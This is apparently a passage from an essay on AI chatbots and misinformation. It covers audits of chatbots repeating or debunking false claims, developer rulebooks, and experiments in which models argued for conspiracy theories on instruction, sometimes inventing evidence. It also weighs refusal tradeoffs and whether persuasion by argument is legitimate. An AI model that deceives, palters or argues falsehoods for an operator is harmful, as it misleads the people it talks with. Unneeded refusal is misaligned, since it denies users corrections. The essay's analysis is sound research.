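On average, the chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time. The standard was fairly strict: an answer had to challenge the claim at the start, analyse it accurately and reach the right conclusion. The remaining quarter therefore included muddled answers as well as complete failures. Meta AI, for instance, attributed a story about Ukrainian soldiers staying illegally in France to the magazine *Le Point*, which had never published it. It didn't mention until the sixth paragraph that it could find no official confirmation.

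NPR also compared how often chatbots and search engines left a falsehood entirely unchallenged. Chatbots did so less often than the ordinary links on the first page of search results, while the AI summaries that some search engines place above those links did so more often.

A chatbot that is right three times in four would help truth considerably even if its false answers were as persuasive as its true ones. If each answer moved people 12 points, and every failure counted as a full argument for the falsehood, the average effect would be 6 points towards the truth. Twelve points may be too high for a single answer, but an AI can persuade people without being told to. In *Just the Facts*, an AI told only to inform people lowered belief in conspiracy theories as much as one that tried to persuade them.

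NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor — January 2026* (2026) was less favourable, reporting that 11 chatbots repeated false claims more than 28 per cent of the time. This result may not be comparable with NPR's. According to The Independent's *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*, an earlier NewsGuard audit also included questions in the style of a "malign actor", which NPR's test did not.

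NewsGuard's older figures, in *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), put the share of false answers from chatbots at 18 per cent in August 2024 and 35 per cent a year later. Over the same period, The Decoder reported, refusals fell from 31 per cent to zero. The remaining answers, which presumably debunked the false claims, must have risen from 51 to 65 per cent. So as refusals disappeared, false answers rose by 17 points and correct ones by 14, which means that refusing had spared people some falsehoods but also denied them some corrections.

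Full Fact, a British fact-checking organisation, recorded 39 major errors by AI models in the first five months of a trial that began in February 2026. Its reporters asked Grok, ChatGPT and several Gemini models a neutral question about each claim shortly before publishing a fact-check of it, and asked again after publication. Full Fact's list of errors from before publication has 33 entries, 27 of which concerned pictures or video. For example, most of the models accepted a fake picture of a damaged aeroplane window as real, and Grok mistook a fire in Saudi Arabia for one in Tel Aviv.

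Full Fact did not give the total number of questions, so nobody can calculate an error rate from its results. OpenAI objected that the trial used a developer interface instead of the ordinary ChatGPT, and links to social media posts instead of the images themselves. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that its own website consistently debunked the same claims. (One of the three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, belonged to what Full Fact described as Google's latest generation.)

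These errors have little to do with a model's willingness to promote falsehoods. A model that would never knowingly promote one will still do so if it mistakes it for the truth. This is most likely with breaking news, when there is little reliable information. Several models corrected their answers once Full Fact had published an article they could find, but two Gemini models still described a fake image of the Earth from the Artemis II mission as real. Morgan Wack, a researcher interviewed by NPR, has similarly found that AI tools make more errors when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

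### What developers have promised

In its *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI promises not to let anyone use them for "targeted or scaled" manipulation. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on an earlier version, lists a rule against helping with the targeted manipulation of political views. This is a platform rule, so it takes priority over instructions from users and from businesses that build on the model.

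Most of the document is less binding. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* explains that users and developers can override many of its guidelines. It also describes a principle called "seek the truth together", which includes not steering users with an agenda. Rules about political or large-scale manipulation don't obviously cover a chatbot telling one person that NASA staged the moon landings, so a model's behaviour in such cases depends heavily on how OpenAI trains it to apply broader principles like this one.

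Anthropic's equivalent is *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which describes the values and behaviour that the company intends Claude to have and which it uses in training. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* adds that the company wants Claude to hold high standards of honesty. However, Mowshowitz notes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework* that Anthropic treats playing devil's advocate as a "performative" assertion rather than lying. This makes sense when everyone involved knows that the AI is playing a part, as when a student practises for a debate, but the participants in the bunking experiments did not know.

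Published rules are an imperfect guide to how models behave. *SpecEval* (2025) audited 16 models from six developers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet averaged 84 per cent for following Anthropic's rules, and GPT-4.1 averaged 79 per cent for following OpenAI's. GPT-4.1 did worse on some important rules, including the one against political manipulation. Among newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 argued for conspiracy theories almost every time Costello and colleagues told it to, while GPT-5.2 usually did not. Few people could have predicted this difference from the two companies' statements about honesty.

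### Who controls the reluctance

One model's reluctance does little to stop a determined operator who can choose another. Three of the four newer models in the bunking experiments usually agreed to promote a conspiracy theory. Some believers may not need a commercial chatbot. *Just Asking Questions* (2025) cites a report by the Australian news site Crikey that conspiracy theorists are building their own. An operator who had to use an older model would lose some persuasive power, but GPT-4o still had more than half the effect of the newer models.

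AI systems' reluctance to argue for falsehoods should help more when no determined operator is promoting the falsehood. Someone who asks a popular chatbot a leading question out of curiosity will probably not look for another one if it disagrees. These people are affected by how the most widely used chatbots behave, not by whether a more compliant one exists.

A harder objection is that a reluctant AI may suppress claims that are unpopular but true. An AI that refused to argue for any of the theories in the bunking experiments would have blocked about 91 falsehoods for every 2 truths. But if one of those truths were a real conspiracy that was still secret, exposing it could matter more than stopping many arguments about Area 51.

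*Truthful AI* recommends that AI systems remain free to propose alternative theories, as long as they do so truthfully, and that methods of deciding what is true should not depend too heavily on past decisions. OpenAI also recognises the danger in stating its rules. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI's New Model Spec Update* quotes the company's view that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda". An AI can avoid much of the problem by setting out the evidence for an unpopular claim without overstating it.

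Researchers could measure the size of the problem by asking reluctant models to argue for conspiracies that really happened, such as the CIA's mind-control research. A model that argues for these as readily as it argues against false theories is responding to the evidence, while one that resists arguing for any conspiracy, true or false, is responding to how the claim sounds. The second model would have resisted arguing for the truth about the CIA before the documents came out.

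A developer could also make a model reluctant to argue for the truth. Costello and colleagues warn that models would comply, and probably succeed, if their designers told them to mislead people. The legal scholar Yuval Shany observes that Anthropic's constitution for Claude does not resolve possible conflicts between Claude's loyalty to the company and its commitment to public trust in information (*Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*). A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Mowshowitz's post about OpenAI worries that a company could publish admirable rules for its public chatbot but give different ones to a more powerful model that it uses internally, for instance for lobbying.

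Models can acquire a slant that their developers didn't intend. NPR describes a study in *Nature* in which models answered questions about China's government and leaders more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers attribute this to the government's control of Chinese-language media, and found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom. A model that seems to favour the truth in English may therefore be less reliable in another language, and English-only audits like NPR's would not detect the difference.

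## If argument does not favour truth, is persuading by argument still legitimate?

People usually accept argument as a way of changing minds and object to manipulation, even when both would produce the same belief. One common justification runs as follows:

1. A way of changing people's beliefs is legitimate only if it tends to move them towards the truth.
2. Argument tends to move people towards the truth, and manipulation does not.
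3. So manipulation is not legitimate, while argument can be.

The experiments bear on the second premise, which is also Alexander's reason for preferring debate to emotive documentaries in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons*. The premise seems false or nearly false for undecided people talking with an AI that may invent evidence. It is more plausible when the listener knows the subject or the AI has to stick to accurate statements. The first premise is a moral claim that no experiment can test, and someone who rejects it can still defend argument whatever the experiments find.

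Three invented conversations help to compare the possible views. A woman asks an AI whether a new vaccine is safe, and in fact it is. Nine trials found no extra side effects, and a tenth found more fainting among the vaccinated. (If chance alone produces a worrying result in one trial in twenty, ten trials of a harmless vaccine have a 40 per cent chance of producing at least one.)

- The mistaken AI sincerely argues that the vaccine is dangerous, because it has found only the tenth trial.
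- The paltering AI argues that the vaccine is safe. It truthfully tells her that nine trials found no extra side effects, and lets her assume that there were only nine.
- The honest AI argues that the vaccine is safe, mentions all ten trials and explains why one odd result is unsurprising.

### Judging argument by its results

The philosopher Alvin Goldman developed the most thorough account of how to judge social practices by their effect on true belief. In *Social Epistemology*, Goldman (1999) calls a practice intellectually good if, on average, it makes its users believe truths more strongly. Raising someone's confidence in a claim from 0.4 to 0.8 is a gain if the claim is true and a loss if it is false. A later paper, also called *Social Epistemology* (Goldman, 2009), lists arguing to persuade others among the practices that can move people towards true or false beliefs. *Veritistic Social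 Epistemology* extends the test to communication technologies.

Goldman doesn't assume that the marketplace of ideas tends to lead people towards the truth. He points out that the phrase could mean either a market without government interference or a wide-open debate, which a government might have to support by, say, requiring broadcasters to give every side free air time. Bayesian reasoning does tend to lead people towards the truth if they give each piece of evidence its correct weight. Goldman admits that this is hard to do, and the people who talked with AI persuaders evidently did not manage it.

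Goldman's test can be applied to the bunking experiments by assuming that an operator has the standard GPT-4o argue for and against conspiracy theories equally often, and that all the theories are false. When the model was free to lie, debunking moved people 12.9 points towards the truth and bunking moved them 11.9 points away from it, an average gain of half a point per conversation. Under the truth constraint, the figures were 11.0 and 4.6, an average gain of 3.2 points. By Goldman's standard, persuasion by the model has almost no claim to legitimacy when the model is free to lie, and a modest claim under the truth constraint.

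But the result depends heavily on how often the AI argues for each side. If the model that was free to lie argued for the truth in nine conversations out of ten, the average gain would be about 10 points, even though its false arguments would be as persuasive as before. Flattery or frightening music would also count as legitimate by this standard if mostly honest people used them. So judging by results can't fully explain why people object to manipulation for a good cause.

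The three vaccine conversations raise the same difficulty. The honest AI passes Goldman's test, which judges practices by their average effect. The mistaken AI leaves the woman further from the truth, but sincere argument by an AI that is usually right could still be a good practice. The paltering AI gives her a true belief, and if it palters only for truths, it seems to pass as easily as the honest one.

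Goldman can reasonably reply that truth is only one value among several, and he accepts that others may sometimes outweigh it. But then an intellectually good practice may still be an illegitimate way to treat someone.

### Respect for the listener's reasoning

Many philosophers instead hold that argument is legitimate because it leaves the listener to judge the reasons for herself. On this view, argument would be legitimate even if it worked equally well for true and false claims.

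Galley (2026), in *The Ethics of Persuasion*, argues that refusing to argue with someone can be disrespectful. In his example, David, a professor who lectures on vaccine misinformation, meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress who believes the government has falsified vaccine science. David says nothing because he thinks she is incapable of following his reasons. Galley calls this paternalistic and argues that David should treat her belief as a mistake she could correct given the right evidence.

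Respect alone may not make persuasion legitimate, however. *Toxic Online Environments are what Makes Rational Persuasion Become Wrongful* (2024) describes someone choosing between two opposed camps on healthy eating, both of which have scientific arguments. She can't tell whose reasons are stronger, so whichever camp she happens to hear first may decide what she eats for years, even though she has responded to reasons and nobody has tricked her.

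Giving reasons can also be disrespectful in itself. Tsai (2014), in *Rational Persuasion as Paternalism*, argues that it is paternalistic when the speaker acts out of distrust in the listener's ability to weigh the evidence, conveys that distrust, and intrudes on a decision that is the listener's to think through. In Tsai's main example, which Galley recounts, Claire has offers from law schools and from doctoral programmes in philosophy. She has a month to decide, but her father, Peter, presents her that same evening with income statistics, placement data and testimonials, all meant to steer her towards law. Even if the information is accurate, Tsai objects that Peter has left her no room to reach her own decision.

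*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* agrees that giving reasons can be objectionable, but holds that the wrong lies in acting against the person's will. Bondy (2024) argues that if rational persuasion is paternalistic at all, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning roughly that it interferes with someone's inquiry for the good of her own understanding. Galley replies that distrust and intrusion come in degrees. For example, Peter could have mentioned one article that Claire might have missed and let her try to change his mind.

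Tsai's criticism fits a debunking AI better than one that deceives people for its operator's benefit, because paternalism aims at the other person's good. A chatbot hardly intrudes when it answers a question, but it might when it responds to a passing remark with several hundred words of unrequested rebuttal.

Galley's demand that persuaders be open to persuasion is harder for an AI to meet if an operator has assigned it a side. Alexander gives a good example of such openness when he compares productive debate to psychotherapy. The therapist and patient test the patient's belief that everyone hates her, and very occasionally, he says, the therapist finds that she is right. An AI instructed to win must keep arguing no matter what the other person tells it, unless it disobeys. Even the honest AI in the vaccine example fully respects the woman only if it would reconsider when she told it about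 an eleventh, much larger trial.

Someone can also give you good reasons without respecting you. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) rejects what he describes as the usual view, that manipulation always bypasses or subverts a person's rational capacities. He takes up Claudia Mills's observation that manipulators judge reasons by whether they work, not by whether they are good, and adds that good reasons often work best. Suppose someone plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months' time. Until then he gives you sensible advice and sound arguments to earn your trust, but he has to leave the country before he can tell the lie. Everything he told you was true, and you had good reason to believe it, but he was manipulating you all along.

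A chatbot could prepare people for a lie in the same way. Jones and colleagues found that a good record makes unsure people more likely to follow a chatbot.

On the respect view, the mistaken AI can act legitimately, as long as it shows the woman its evidence and accepts correction. The paltering AI acts illegitimately because it deliberately keeps a trial from her, so she has no chance to weigh it.

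### What the speaker owes the listener

*Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (Breakey, 2023) examines cases very like the paltering AI. A persuader who believes a claim hides a true fact that the listener would probably count against it, fearing that the fact would mislead her. The listener has no strong reason to expect the persuader to hide it. Breakey calls this rational manipulation and considers it wrong in ordinary circumstances, even when the claim is true.

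One of his reasons is that the woman never agreed to hear only part of the case. Another is that her belief is fragile, because if she later reads about the tenth trial, she may abandon her correct belief and stop trusting the source. This second reason should also matter to someone who cares only about truth.

Breakey adds that persuaders tend to overrate their own judgement. An operator who lets an AI palter whenever it seems to be right will also let it palter when it is confidently wrong, because nobody can tell the two cases apart at the time. The mistaken AI would then hide the nine reassuring trials if it found them.

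Whether it is legitimate to argue only one side depends largely on what the listener expects. Breakey allows lawyers, salespeople and politicians to do so, as long as they don't lie, because their audience knows to look elsewhere for the other side. A persuader with little time may also concentrate on the strongest points, but that excuse doesn't apply in a long discussion. It would also be a weak excuse for a chatbot, which can make many claims in a few minutes.

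This suggests that legitimacy depends on the speaker's sincerity, accuracy, and openness about which side it is on. Sincerity is the hardest to judge in a language model because it is unclear what the model believes. A workable substitute is to compare what it argues with the answer it would give if nobody had assigned it a side. By that standard, the bunking AI was usually insincere. It was also often inaccurate and never open about its instructions. The mistaken AI is sincere but inaccurate. If it could easily have searched for more trials, its developer has been careless, which is a lesser fault than deceit.

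Breakey also proposes a "sunlight test", which a method of persuasion fails if it stops working once the listener understands it. Two experiments give a rough idea of how AI persuaders would do on this test. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's campaign chatbot lost half its effect when people read its instructions, which means a large part of its influence depended on hiding them. By contrast, the debunking AI in *Just the Facts* lost little or none of its effect when people knew its aim beforehand.

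In the usual version of that debunking conversation, participants were not told its aim. If telling them reduces an honest debunker's persuasiveness as little as the experiment suggests, there is little excuse for not doing so.

Conditions on the speaker are easier to apply than judging by results, because an operator can follow them without first settling which side is right. They also improve the results, since the truth constraint restored some advantage to truth. But the speaker needs to be open as well as accurate, because an AI can mislead people by choosing which accurate claims to present.

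### Refusing to be persuaded

A listener who can't tell which speakers are honest has to decide what to do. Alexander defends one answer in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, an essay first posted in 2013. When he was young, he read Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, and found it obviously correct. He then found the rebuttals obviously correct too, and then the rebuttals of those rebuttals.

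Reading other eccentric historians freed Alexander. They explained Noah's Flood as a memory of the fall of Atlantis, a change in the Earth's orbit, a lost Ice Age civilisation or giant waves from a meteor strike. Each case seemed practically proven, but the theories contradicted one another, so his sense that a theory was proven could be right at most one time in four. He concluded that he could not judge arguments about ancient history and decided to accept what professors of archaeology believe. If someone now offers him a brilliant argument that the early Bronze Age was nothing like the standard account, he will agree that it makes sense but refuse to change his mind.

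He calls this the correct Bayesian response. If false arguments sound just as convincing to him as true ones, then finding an argument convincing has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change his beliefs. The bunking experiments put many undecided people in this position. If someone knows that an AI could have moved her belief in a theory about 12 points in either direction, she learns almost nothing about whether the theory is true from being persuaded by the AI.

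The defence justifies ignoring only some arguments. Alexander still trusts his own reasoning on most subjects, and sets it aside mainly when he faces notoriously deceptive arguments in fields he knows little about. Listening also makes sense when a claim is easy to check, as in the bat-and-ball problem, or when the speaker has no side to defend.

The main drawback is that a person who ignores convincing arguments ignores the true ones too. She keeps the beliefs she started with, which protects her only if they are mostly right. Alexander notes that people who grow up in certain circles find it weird to hear that astrology doesn't work, so ignoring convincing arguments would keep them believing in it. He also thinks that people who follow convincing arguments are more likely to fall for pseudohistory or quack medicine, but that only they can discover that something everyone takes for granted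 is wrong.

Medicine reduces the harm by not relying on individual doctors to judge each new argument. Alexander describes doctors who ignore exciting new studies until repeated trials and meta-analyses have confirmed them, and institutions that evaluate the studies for them. True claims still gain acceptance, but slowly.

This kind of caution also complicates Galley's view that people can have a moral duty to engage sincerely with someone who tries to persuade them, at least when that person has wronged them and is apologising. A listener hardly seems to owe the same to a chatbot that has been told to win and will not consider her reasons in return. Rebecca, the waitress, may be able to follow David's evidence and still refuse to be moved by it, perhaps because she has learned that clever strangers can make anything sound true. Her caution could be as reasonable as Alexander's, but it would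 leave her with a false belief about vaccines.
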